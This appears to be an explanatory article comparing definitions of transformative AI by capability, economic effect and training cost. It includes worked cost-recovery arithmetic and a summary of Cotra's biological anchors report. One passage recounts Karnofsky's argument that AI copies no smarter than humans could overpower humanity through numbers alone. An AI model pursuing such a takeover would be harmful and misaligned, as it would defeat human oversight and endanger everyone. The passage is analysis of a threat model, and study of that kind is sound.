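# Defining transformative AI by capability or by training cost

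## What "transformative AI" means and what training cost measures

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term in 2016 to describe the kind of AI its grants should address. Forecasters, economists and policy researchers later started using it too.

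A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive depends on which systems count as transformative. One kind of definition is based on what a system can do, such as whether it could take over half of the work that people now do for pay. Another includes the amount of computation or money it took to train the system. The same system can meet one definition and fail the other, so a forecast based on one may be of little use for predicting when a system will meet the other.

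### Karnofsky's definitions

The standard wording is that of Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post he wrote as head of Open Philanthropy. Roughly, he said, transformative AI is AI that "precipitates" a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits any of three descriptions:

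- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could perform, unaided, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages, at costs "in the same range" as employing humans.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI, advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

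Only the description about jobs mentions cost, and it means the cost of running the system. An employer pays a wage for every hour of work, so the comparable figure for an AI system is what it costs to use once it exists. The definition doesn't mention training cost. A company could spend a hundred billion dollars on training, and its system would still qualify if an hour of the system's work then cost about as much as an hour of a person's. The description about scientists has no price limit, though it is hard to see how an extremely expensive AI scientist could drive an industrial revolution.

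Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, if governments forbade companies to deploy an AI that could do half the world's jobs, the AI would meet the detailed definition without causing the transition that the rough one requires. An AI that never works unaided might also make human scientists so productive that such a transition follows, yet arguably fit none of the descriptions in the detailed definition. Karnofsky still thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too.

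He also meant the term to be broader than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. An AI that was superb at designing experiments and poor at most other things could be transformative without being general. But the required effect is enormous. Open Philanthropy later published a note saying that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller, along the lines of the "fourth industrial revolution". The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the change after the Black Death or the two world wars.

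### Half of all work

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used a numerical threshold instead of a historical comparison. They defined transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing humans for 50% or more of economically useful work. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. Without using the term "transformative AI", they asked when AI systems could feasibly do a given share of the tasks that humans do for pay, at or above the level of a typical human. The median answers for an even chance were 10 years for half of those tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%.

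This looks close to Karnofsky's description about jobs, since both draw the line at half. But the survey questions don't mention price, so an AI that did half of all tasks at a hundred times the human wage would count under the questions but not under Karnofsky's description. The questions also differ from the survey's own definition. The definition refers to "replacing humans", a change in the labour market that happens only if employers act, while the questions ask whether AI could feasibly do a task, which is a fact about the AI. The questions are also about tasks rather than jobs, and as the survey paper notes, an AI might do half of a lawyer's work without replacing the lawyer.

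The same authors remarked that their field had reached no consensus on how much change should count. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) called the term "poorly defined and often used ambiguously" and compared four versions of it. One, from the policy researcher Allan Dafoe, refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" but doesn't define "radical". They found Gruetzemacher's own 50% test little better, because it sets only a lower bound. They proposed using "transformative AI" for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and "radically transformative AI" for changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In these terms, Karnofsky's concept is radically transformative AI.

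The split did not end the confusion. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, uses "transformative AI" without a modifier to mean AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. That is a far higher bar than half of all work, and this definition also gives no training cost.

### Ability, effect and cost

A definition of transformative AI can depend on what the system can do, how it affects the world, or what it costs. Karnofsky's rough definition depends only on the effect. His description about jobs combines ability with running cost.

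People ultimately care about effects, but effects make an awkward test because they depend on much besides the AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of mass surveillance, which is already technically possible with enough money; whether a government uses it to crush dissent depends more on politics than on technology. They concede that if transformative AI is defined by its effects, nobody can say for certain in advance which systems qualify.

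Hindsight does not fully solve the problem either, because the word "precipitates" can leave it unclear when transformative AI first existed. Suppose the AI of 2025 would need ten years to bring about an industrial-scale transition if all AI progress stopped there, while the AI of 2026 would need only one. Progress does not stop, so the 2026 systems bring about the transition in 2027. Transformative AI could be dated to 2025, when AI was first capable of bringing about the transition, or to 2026, when the systems that did so appeared.

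If "precipitates" means "actually causes", the answer is 2026. If it means "is enough to cause", the answer is 2025 or earlier, because the 2025 systems would have brought about the transition in 2035 even if every laboratory had closed at the end of 2025. The AI of 2020 might also have been enough, given sixty years. Some forecasters think today's systems would eventually transform the world, which on this reading would make those systems transformative AI already. Open Philanthropy's note leans towards the earlier dates. It says that developments in AI might "lock in" the impact well before most of it arrives, just as the impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810.

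A forecaster can repair the definition by adding a time limit. "Would cause the transition within five years if progress stopped" includes the 2026 systems but not the 2025 systems, while a fifteen-year limit includes both. Either limit is workable, but the forecaster has to choose it because the word "precipitates" doesn't specify a time limit.

Tests of capability and tests of training cost both avoid this problem, because neither depends on how the system later affects the world. Training cost has the added advantage that the developer knows it before anyone else uses the system.

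### How people count the cost

Training is the process by which a computer adjusts the numbers inside an AI model until the model does its task well. A developer might spend $100 million on training, most of it before the model is released. Running the finished model is a separate expense that grows with use, say $5 for each hour of work. A model can be very expensive to train and cheap to run, or the reverse.

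Training cost can be stated in money or in computation. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. A model's training computation is the total FLOP performed by all the chips over the whole training run.

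A raw count of training compute doesn't reflect improvements in method. If a new training method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a result that took an older method 10²⁶, the new run has an *effective compute* of 10²⁶ FLOP relative to the older method. Effective compute tracks performance better than the raw count does, but it is an estimate, because someone has to work out how much compute the older method would have needed, usually without running it.

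### Three ways to put training cost into a definition

A *compute line* is the minimum amount of training computation a system needs to count as transformative AI. People normally use it as a proxy for ability, assuming that models trained with more computation can do more.

An *affordability condition* requires that the system be cheap enough to train. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023), which offered prizes for essays on the arrival of AGI, defines AGI as AI that someone can "quickly and affordably" train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". This definition sets separate requirements for training cost and running cost but gives no figure for either. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who entered the contest, set the human cost at $25 an hour.

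A *cost-recovery condition* requires a system to earn back its training cost. A system that cost $1 billion to train, costs $10 an hour to run and sells its work at $15 an hour earns $5 an hour towards that cost, so it must sell 200 million hours of work to break even. That is as many hours as 100,000 full-time workers work in a year, at 2,000 hours each. Whether a system meets the condition therefore depends on demand, so a system that was expensive to train can meet it when a cheaper one with fewer customers does not.

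The compute line and the affordability condition are simpler. The first sets a minimum for training compute, and the second sets a maximum for training cost. Suppose that a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that two systems have exactly the same abilities. One took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and cost $1 billion. The other used a better method, took 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $10 million. Only the first system passes a compute line of 10²⁶ FLOP, and only the second falls under a price ceiling of $100 million. At this exchange rate, $100 million buys exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, so any system above or below that point passes one rule and fails the other.

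The two rules also give different results as technology improves. The first system to reach a new level of ability is likely to be expensive, so it may exceed a compute threshold immediately but fail an affordability condition for years. Later developers find better methods and reach the same ability with less computation. Their systems become affordable but can fall below the compute threshold, even though they can do everything the first one could. A threshold stated in effective compute would still include them, but applying it requires an estimate rather than just a count of the computation used.

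### Why a date needs a threshold

A timeline model is a quantitative model that estimates when AI will reach some stated level. It usually starts from a quantity that grows over time, such as the computation used in the largest training runs. To estimate a year, the modeller must set a threshold and project the growth forward until the quantity reaches it.

The choice of threshold also affects the predicted date. If the measured quantity doubles at a steady pace, raising the threshold by a factor of *k* delays the date by log₂(*k*) doublings. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee showed their respondents a 2018 OpenAI chart in which the computation behind leading AI results doubled every 3.5 months. At that pace, a threshold a thousand times higher would be reached about ten doublings later, or just under three years. If doubling took a year, the same increase would delay the date by about ten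 years.

A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can use training cost without making it part of the definition. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, for example, defines a "transformative model" by its effects and uses the cost of training one to estimate when someone will build it.

Survey forecasts also depend heavily on the threshold. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the latest round of a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which analysed answers that 1,580 AI researchers gave in December 2024. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% point at 2098. This 56-year gap between the two questions is much larger than the change since the previous round, when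 the date for tasks was 2047. That forecast moved by only five years over a year of rapid progress in AI.

A consistent forecaster should not put occupations later than tasks, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do the tasks that make up every occupation. The half-century gap in the survey's answers should therefore not be taken as the real distance between the two. The researchers who ran the survey say they do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and framing may explain part of it. The 2016 round also had a large gap, with answers of 45 years for tasks and 120 for jobs, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the task figures, which give the nearer date, have been far more widely reported.

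Individual forecasts are also hard to compare because, as Ord (2026) warns in *Broad Timelines*, people use each term differently. In his examples, Daniel Kokotajlo's median is 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil's is 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's own is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Some of the spread comes from disagreement about AI and some from the different targets, but the dates alone don't show how much comes from each.

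Narrower targets are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Predicting what this would mean for the economy or for anyone's safety requires a separate forecast.

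A reader of Ord's essay objected that his milestones were vague and differed significantly from one another. Ord agreed that they could diverge, but said he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose, which is to estimate how long people have to prepare. His example was AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs. A forecaster using that threshold has to work out how hard the final 1% will be, and some of those jobs may stay with humans only because the law requires a person to be responsible. The forecast date could then move back by years for a reason unrelated to how powerful the AI is.

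## A system that does the work of a hundred people

Suppose a company trains an AI system that can do the work of a hundred skilled office workers. Some definitions would count it as transformative AI and others would not, even though everyone agrees about what it can do. The number of workers is illustrative and does not come from a published forecast, and the prices below are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

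### What the hundred people stand for

The phrase could mean that one copy of the system works a hundred times as fast as a person, or that a hundred copies each do one person's job. It could also mean that the system solves problems that would otherwise take a team of a hundred.

A copy that thinks a hundred times as fast as a human performs about a hundred times as many operations per second as a copy working at human speed, so it needs roughly as much hardware as a hundred of those copies and costs about the same to run. The fast copy is better at work in which each step depends on the one before. It might take four days to finish a proof that would take one human-speed copy a year, whereas if a hundred human-speed copies shared the proof, most of them would be idle most of the time.

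*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future system with both advantages. Its owner could run millions of instances on unrelated tasks, each absorbing information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow equipment or software might delay it. At 100 times human speed, a single instance would do the work of a hundred people.

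Claiming that a system can solve what a team of a hundred people can solve is stronger than claiming that it can do as much work as a hundred individuals. A good laboratory of a hundred chemists achieves things that the same chemists would not achieve working alone, because its members have different training and catch each other's mistakes. Copies of one model share the same training and may all make the same mistake, so buying hardware to run more of them doesn't guarantee that they will match the laboratory.

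The rest of the example uses the simplest meaning, in which a hundred copies each replace one full-time skilled person. A *human-equivalent* is the work that replaces one such person, and a *deployment* is a set of a hundred human-equivalents. The number depends more on the hardware than on the model, because any model that can replace one skilled worker can replace a hundred once someone rents enough chips. The hard part to forecast is therefore the first human-equivalent.

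### Earning back the training cost

Let *C* be the cost of training the system and *L* the number of years it stays in use. Let *V* be the yearly value of one deployment and *R* its yearly running cost. Each deployment earns *V* − *R* a year, so the number of deployments the company needs to break even is

*C* / (*L* × (*V* − *R*)).

If a skilled person costs $200,000 a year, a deployment that does the work of a hundred is worth $20 million a year. If it costs $5 million a year to run and stays in use for two years, it earns $15 million a year, or $30 million in total. If training costs $1 billion, one deployment recovers 3% of that, and the company needs about 33 to break even.

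| Training cost | Share recovered by one deployment | Deployments needed | People's work replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 30% | about 3.3 | about 330 |
| $1 billion | 3% | about 33 | about 3,300 |
| $10 billion | 0.3% | about 333 | about 33,000 |

A single deployment fails the cost-recovery condition at all three prices, although the system has the same abilities in every row. A system could also break even with a much smaller economic effect than an industrial revolution. Many large companies employ more than 33,000 people, so a $10 billion system could pay for itself without visibly affecting the wider economy.

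The formula assumes that the developer collects the full value of the work, but competition could prevent that. If competitors pushed the price of a deployment down from $20 million a year to $8 million, the developer would earn $3 million a year on each and would need 167 deployments to recover $1 billion. At $5 million, it would recover nothing. Customers would get the same work at any of these prices and would be better off at the lower ones. A system can therefore fail the condition because its developer has strong competitors, which is little reason to think it less transformative.

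The system's useful life matters just as much. If a better model replaces it after six months instead of two years, the break-even number rises from 33 to 133.

A model can realistically have a short commercial life. *Can AI companies become profitable*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the finances of GPT-5 while it was OpenAI's flagship model, from August to December 2025. OpenAI's revenue in that period was about $6 billion. It spent about $4 billion on computation to run its models, which left $2 billion to cover three other kinds of running cost before any could go towards training.

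Epoch AI could not isolate GPT-5, because OpenAI was selling GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o alongside it and customers paid for products such as ChatGPT. The estimate therefore covers the whole bundle. Epoch AI also derived the $4 billion indirectly, by taking public estimates of OpenAI's spending for the whole year and assigning part of it to these months in proportion to revenue. Applying a cost-recovery condition to any particular model would require similar choices, and different choices could change whether the model meets the condition.

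Amodei has argued that individual models can be profitable while the company that makes them loses more money every year. Dubach quotes his example in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the company spends $1 billion training a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion training a third. The first two models each bring in twice what they cost to train, but the company's yearly loss grows from $100 million to $800 million and then to $8 billion.

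Amodei acknowledges the cost of running the models but leaves it out of the example for simplicity. If running costs took two-thirds of revenue, as computation alone did in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, the 2023 model would have only about $67 million of its $200 million in revenue left, too little to recover the $100 million spent on training. This doesn't show whether any real model made a profit, because the two sets of figures describe different companies, one of them hypothetical. But it shows that "revenue exceeds training cost" is a much weaker condition than the one in the formula, which subtracts running costs first.

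### How many copies the training hardware can run

When training ends, the chips used for it are free for other work. A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP that lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, needs hardware that performs 10²³ FLOP per second. If one human-equivalent takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a figure from the biological anchors report, that hardware could run ten million human-equivalents at once.

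Conversely, hardware that can run only a hundred human-equivalents performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In 10⁷ seconds it could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold used in the European Union's AI law. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would take about 32,000 years.

It would therefore be odd for a developer to finish a 10³⁰ FLOP training run with a system that does the work of only a hundred people. The developer could choose to run only a hundred copies, but they would use one hundred-thousandth of its hardware. Developers that reach a compute threshold that high can run an enormous workforce, provided their model is good enough to do the work.

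Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) contains the best-known version of this calculation, which he used to argue that AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity through numbers alone. He also assumed a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, but he estimated that each copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run, a hundredth of the figure above. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The same computation could run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this with a world working-age population of about 5 billion.

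If each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the same computation is enough for about 3 million years of work instead of 300 million. Karnofsky also took his figures from the biological anchors report, and said his figure for running each copy was well within that report's margin of error. The size of the workforce is therefore very uncertain, but both numbers are far above a hundred people.

Readers of Karnofsky's post questioned whether the developer could afford to run the copies. A developer that owns its supercomputer can use it once training ends, but one that rents has to pay again, and would have little left if it had spent 99% of its budget on training. One reply was that investors who had funded a speculative project would probably offer at least as much again once it worked, and that computation keeps getting cheaper, so before long someone would have twice as much of it as the training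 took.

The reply is convincing, but the argument holds without it. A company with a hundredth of its training budget left could pay for about 3 million years of work by Karnofsky's figures, or 32,000 years at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The lower number is enough to run 320 deployments for a year, each doing the work of a hundred people.

Karnofsky treated his total as a starting point, because the copies could earn money and use it to rent more hardware. He also warned that the biological anchors report is a "bounding exercise" and doesn't literally predict that transformative AI will arrive as one system from one huge training run.

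### Putting the money and the hardware together

The running cost of $5 million a year fits these hardware figures if chips are cheap enough. For example, if a chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and rents for $2.50 an hour, one human-equivalent needs ten chips and costs $25 an hour. A person paid $200,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work costs $100 an hour. A hundred human-equivalents need a thousand chips, which cost $5 million to rent for 2,000 hours.

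At this price a dollar buys about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the $1 billion system took about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. If training lasted 10⁷ seconds, the same hardware could then run about 14,400 human-equivalents, or 144 deployments. The company needs 33 deployments to break even, or 23% of that capacity.

A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $700 billion. Breaking even would take about 23,000 deployments, which is again 23% of the 100,000 the hardware could supply. This share is the same for a run of any size, because the training cost and the number of copies both grow in proportion to the run. On these assumptions, a developer always has enough chips to recover its training cost. It may not have enough customers, since 23,000 deployments replace 2.3 million skilled workers.

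A developer that owns its chips must also decide how much of their price to count as training cost. If an $8 billion data centre lasts four years and training occupies it for six months, training accounts for $1 billion, but the developer still had to raise $8 billion before it could start. The system would meet an affordability condition with a $2 billion ceiling if the $1 billion figure were used, but not if the $8 billion figure were.

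### Assumptions that change the number of copies

The estimate of ten million copies depends most on how much computation each human-equivalent needs. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes them more capable but takes more computation. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that developers can reduce training computation by raising running computation by a factor of between a hundred and a million, depending on the task.

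If each human-equivalent needed a hundred times as much computation as before, the hardware from the 10³⁰ FLOP run would support 100,000 of them instead of ten million. If each needed a million times as much, the hardware would support only ten, too few for the hundred-person system. A developer making this trade would also have spent less on training and might own fewer chips, which would reduce the number further.

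As the computation needed to run the system increases, deployments become unprofitable long before chips run out. A fourfold increase raises the cost of a deployment from $5 million to $20 million a year, the full value of its work. Beyond that, every deployment loses money, and no number of them can recover the training cost. The system could still do everything that a hundred people do, so it would pass a test of ability alone but fail any test that requires it to cost no more than they do.

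Developers can also make the opposite trade. According to *GATE*, extra training can reduce running computation by a factor of ten. In the hundred-person example, this would save $4.5 million a year on each deployment, or $9 million over two years. If the extra training cost $1 billion, about 111 deployments running for two years would recover it. A company that expects many customers therefore has a reason to spend more on training than the system's abilities require, and this extra training alone may push the system over a compute threshold.

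*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers the more extreme possibility that the earliest human-level systems will be barely human-level even on the world's largest computing clusters. Each cluster would then run one human-equivalent instead of ten million. A cluster performing 10²³ FLOP per second would contain a hundred million of the chips described above, and an hour of the system's work would cost $250 million. Such a system would be a scientific landmark but would have almost no direct economic effect until someone found a cheaper way to run it.

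Large training runs tend to produce models that take little computation to run compared with their training. Developers who make a model larger usually also give it more data, so training computation grows roughly as the square of the computation needed to run the model. A training run a hundred times as large then yields a model that takes ten times as much computation to run, and the hardware that trained it can run ten times as many copies as before. Long reasoning weakens this pattern because it increases the computation needed to run a model without making the model larger.

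A model also has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, which a count of FLOP doesn't measure. Suppose each copy of the system produces ten word-fragments a second and performs two operations on each stored number per fragment. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the model would have 5 × 10¹⁴ stored numbers, which take up 500 terabytes at one byte each. If a chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, holding the model takes 5,000 chips, five times as many as the hundred-person deployment has. Copies can share one set of stored numbers, so those 5,000 chips could serve 500 human-equivalents, but no smaller installation would work.

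A model one-hundredth the size that produced a thousand fragments of reasoning a second would use the same amount of computation and fit on 50 chips. In either case, each copy needs extra memory for its current task. The speed at which chips can read from memory also often limits how fast they generate text, so they may run fewer copies than their training speed suggests.

Accounting for working hours increases the estimate. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so a copy that never stops does the work of 4.4 people. About 23 copies could replace a hundred workers, and ten million could replace 44 million. Running copies continuously helps a company that owns its chips and would otherwise leave them idle at night. A company that rents chips by the hour still pays the same amount, because the work takes the same number of chip-hours.

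People may still have to check the work. If every ten human-equivalents needed one human reviewer on $200,000 a year, a deployment would cost another $2 million a year and the break-even number would rise from 33 to 38. That increase is small, but good reviewers might be scarce, and ten million human-equivalents would need a million of them. One of Karnofsky's readers also raised the possibility that a system which has to keep learning while it works might keep using a large part of its training computation indefinitely. Training cost and running cost would then no longer be clearly separate.

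### Does training cost matter if copies are free?

Once a company has trained a model, it can copy the file for almost nothing, so it is unclear why the training cost should affect whether the system is transformative. Karnofsky compares this to Microsoft Windows, which was expensive to develop but costs each user very little to run.

For a system that already exists, this objection is largely right. The training money has already been spent, and the owner gains from every deployment that earns more than it costs to run. A customer deciding whether to replace a hundred employees doesn't care whether the developer spent $1 billion or $10 billion. Training cost matters earlier, when the developer decides whether to build the system, because few companies will spend $10 billion without a prospect of getting it back. It therefore belongs in an estimate of when the system will appear, but is much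 harder to justify as part of a test of whether the system is transformative.

Hardware limits the number of AI workers, even though copying the model is free. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the researcher Carl Shulman says it makes little sense to speak of having a hundred Microsoft Windows, since anyone can make as many copies as they need. The amount people spend on hardware does matter, however. In the example above, a hundred human-equivalents need a thousand chips, no matter how many copies of the file there are. Shulman points out that a developer can also use some of those chips to train a larger model, which may bring greater gains than running more copies of the old one.

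Demand also limits the number of copies. The roboticist Rodney Brooks agrees that extra copies of software cost nothing to make if the machines to run them already exist, but he says software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, since businesses don't rebuild themselves around a product just because it is available. Slow adoption is unlikely to stop a $1 billion system from recovering its cost, because it needs only 33 customers, but it is a serious problem for a $700 billion system that has to replace 2.3 million workers within two years.

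A large supply of AI workers would also reduce the value of each one's work. The formula fixes the value of a human-equivalent at $200,000 a year however many there are. If ten million of them competed for the same kinds of job and the value fell to $50,000, a deployment would be worth $5 million a year, the same as its running cost. The developer would then have no reason to run more copies and would recover none of its training cost from the ones it had.

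### Cost recovery as a meaning of "transformative"

In an online discussion of AI timelines, one participant listed several possible meanings of "transformative" and asked another which ones they agreed with. Some concerned the kinds of work AI could do. Others were financial, including whether a model's revenue covers the cost of training it.

The participant thought the financial tests were important, because they determine whether developers can pay for ever larger training runs, but wasn't sure how to turn them into a definition. Existing models seemed likely to earn back their training cost given enough time, and OpenAI might already have broken even on GPT-4, though the participant was unsure. GPT-4 may therefore have passed such a test already, so passing it is weak evidence that AI is changing the world as much as industrialisation did.

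A deadline could make the test stricter, and the test needs one for the same reason that "precipitates" does in Karnofsky's definition. The useful life in the formula already serves as a deadline. But a strict deadline wouldn't help with systems that are designed to earn nothing. If a developer gave the hundred-person system away and millions of people ran it on their own hardware, it could transform the economy without recovering any of its training cost.

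Cost recovery is more useful for predicting what developers can afford next. In Amodei's example, each model costs ten times as much as the last but brings in only twice its training cost, so the company depends on outside investors. The $1 billion system would need 33 deployments to recover its own cost, and about 367 to also pay for a $10 billion successor.

The participant judged how transformative AI would be by the breadth of its effect, which doesn't depend on what the AI cost to train. They guessed that AI able to do tasks that take experts a few days could make software engineering ten times faster. They thought that alone would be "mildly transformative", but the same speed-up across many fields would be a huge deal. Good robotics would matter but wouldn't be essential.

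### The verdicts

Some published definitions combine ability with a low running cost. Paul Christiano, in *Self driving car bets*, uses "transformative AI" for systems with as much economic impact as low-cost simulations of arbitrary human experts. In 2023 he gave them roughly a 30% chance of arriving by July 2033. The hundred-person system is cheap enough at $25 an hour, but it would also have to cover every field of expertise and be available in as many copies as customers wanted. Other definitions require a large economic result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP among the proposed tests for AGI.

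The table applies several rules to two systems with the same abilities and the same running cost. One cost $1 billion to train. The other was trained with a less efficient method that took 10³⁰ FLOP and about $700 billion, so its developer has far more hardware to run copies on. All the figures assume that training took 10⁷ seconds, that each system stays in use for two years and that a deployment keeps its value of $20 million a year.

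The compute line in the table is 10³⁰ FLOP. *GATE*'s default requirement for automating every task is much higher, at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute. Both systems would fail a line set there if neither got credit for better algorithms. The affordability condition caps training cost at $100 million.

| Rule | $1 billion system, one deployment | $1 billion system, 144 deployments | $700 billion system, 100,000 deployments |
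|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy can do a skilled person's job | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| It does so at human cost or less | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| It causes a change like the industrial revolution | Fails | Fails | Unclear: ten million workers, perhaps many of them in research |
| Compute line | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Affordability condition | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cost-recovery condition | Fails: recovers 3% | Passes: needs about 33 deployments | Passes if about 23,000 deployments find customers |
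| $100 billion in profit | Fails | Fails: earns about $3.3 billion | Passes if demand holds up |

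## The biological anchors report: a capability threshold dated by the price of training

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast that uses training cost to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, but not to define it.

### What counts as a transformative model

Cotra called her target a *transformative model*, meaning a single trained model that, if people ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured the change by economic growth. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she said growth would have to become about ten times faster, so that the world economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25.

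The test assumes that the model is deployed in the economy that exists when training ends. For a model trained in 2020 to pass, the economy would have had to double by about 2024. This gives the definition a time limit, which the word "precipitates" does not provide in Karnofsky's version.

The definition sets no limit on training cost. It involves running cost indirectly, through Cotra's example of a "virtual human" that could do whatever a remote worker does, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thought such a model would meet the definition but probably exceed it, since a transformative model might be superhuman at some tasks and have gaps elsewhere.

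She also told Filan that assuming a single model was a simplification, and that several specialised models might together transform the economy sooner. A shortage of training data, or of simulated environments for a model to practise in, might delay developers even after they could afford the computation. She thought these possibilities mattered less than the uncertainty already in her estimate of the computation required, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

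Older forecasts used roughly the price of running a human-level system, not training one. Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000, which tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that having a computer able to run the brain's "program" doesn't give developers the program. They have to search for it by training, which costs far more than running the result.

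### The formula

Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

- *F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per *subjective second*, the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it needs to process three or four words, however fast the computer runs.
- *H* is the *effective horizon length*, in subjective seconds. It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.
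- *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- *K* and *α* describe how the need for training data grows with the size of the model. Together, *K* × *P*ᵅ is the number of stretches of experience, each of length *H*, that the model needs.

Cotra worked through a small example, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours of play to get good at a new game, so she set *H* at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She guessed that a model smaller than a mouse's brain would be enough, with about 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With *K* at 1,700 and *α* at 0.8, the model would need about 65 billion one-hour practice sessions. Training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million at her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

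An *α* of 0.8 means a model ten times as large needs about 6.3 times as much experience. It also performs about ten times as many operations per second, so training it takes about 63 times as much computation.

For the transformative model, Cotra started from a colleague's estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She divided this by ten because the model need not match a person at everything, then multiplied by about a hundred because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. An eye, for example, is smaller and sharper than a camera and takes fewer resources to make. The result is an *F* of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second.

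To estimate *P*, the number of parameters, she looked at the neural networks of the time, which performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input. A model working at human speed might process an input between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

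### How long before the model gets feedback

Cotra considered *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

A short horizon is enough for work that comes in small, repetitive pieces. In a customer-service call, the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said, and a developer can judge the reply without waiting for the call to end. Cotra thought models trained this way could automate over 5% of the economically valuable work people do, or make it much more efficient.

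The case for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would have to replace workers in jobs missing from its training data. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning method that good by hand, and thought they would have to train a model to be a good learner. Evolution did something similar to animals, whose success at learning showed up over lifetimes of months or years. She therefore thought it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

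Developers might shorten the horizon in several ways. A person can reward behaviour that usually turns out well later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. A match of the video game DOTA lasted about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for its mediocre strategy.

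Real training would mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's sketches, some fraction of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

She therefore made three estimates. The short range runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium range from about 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long range from about 12 days to 32 years. The median training requirements for these ranges are about 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP, respectively.

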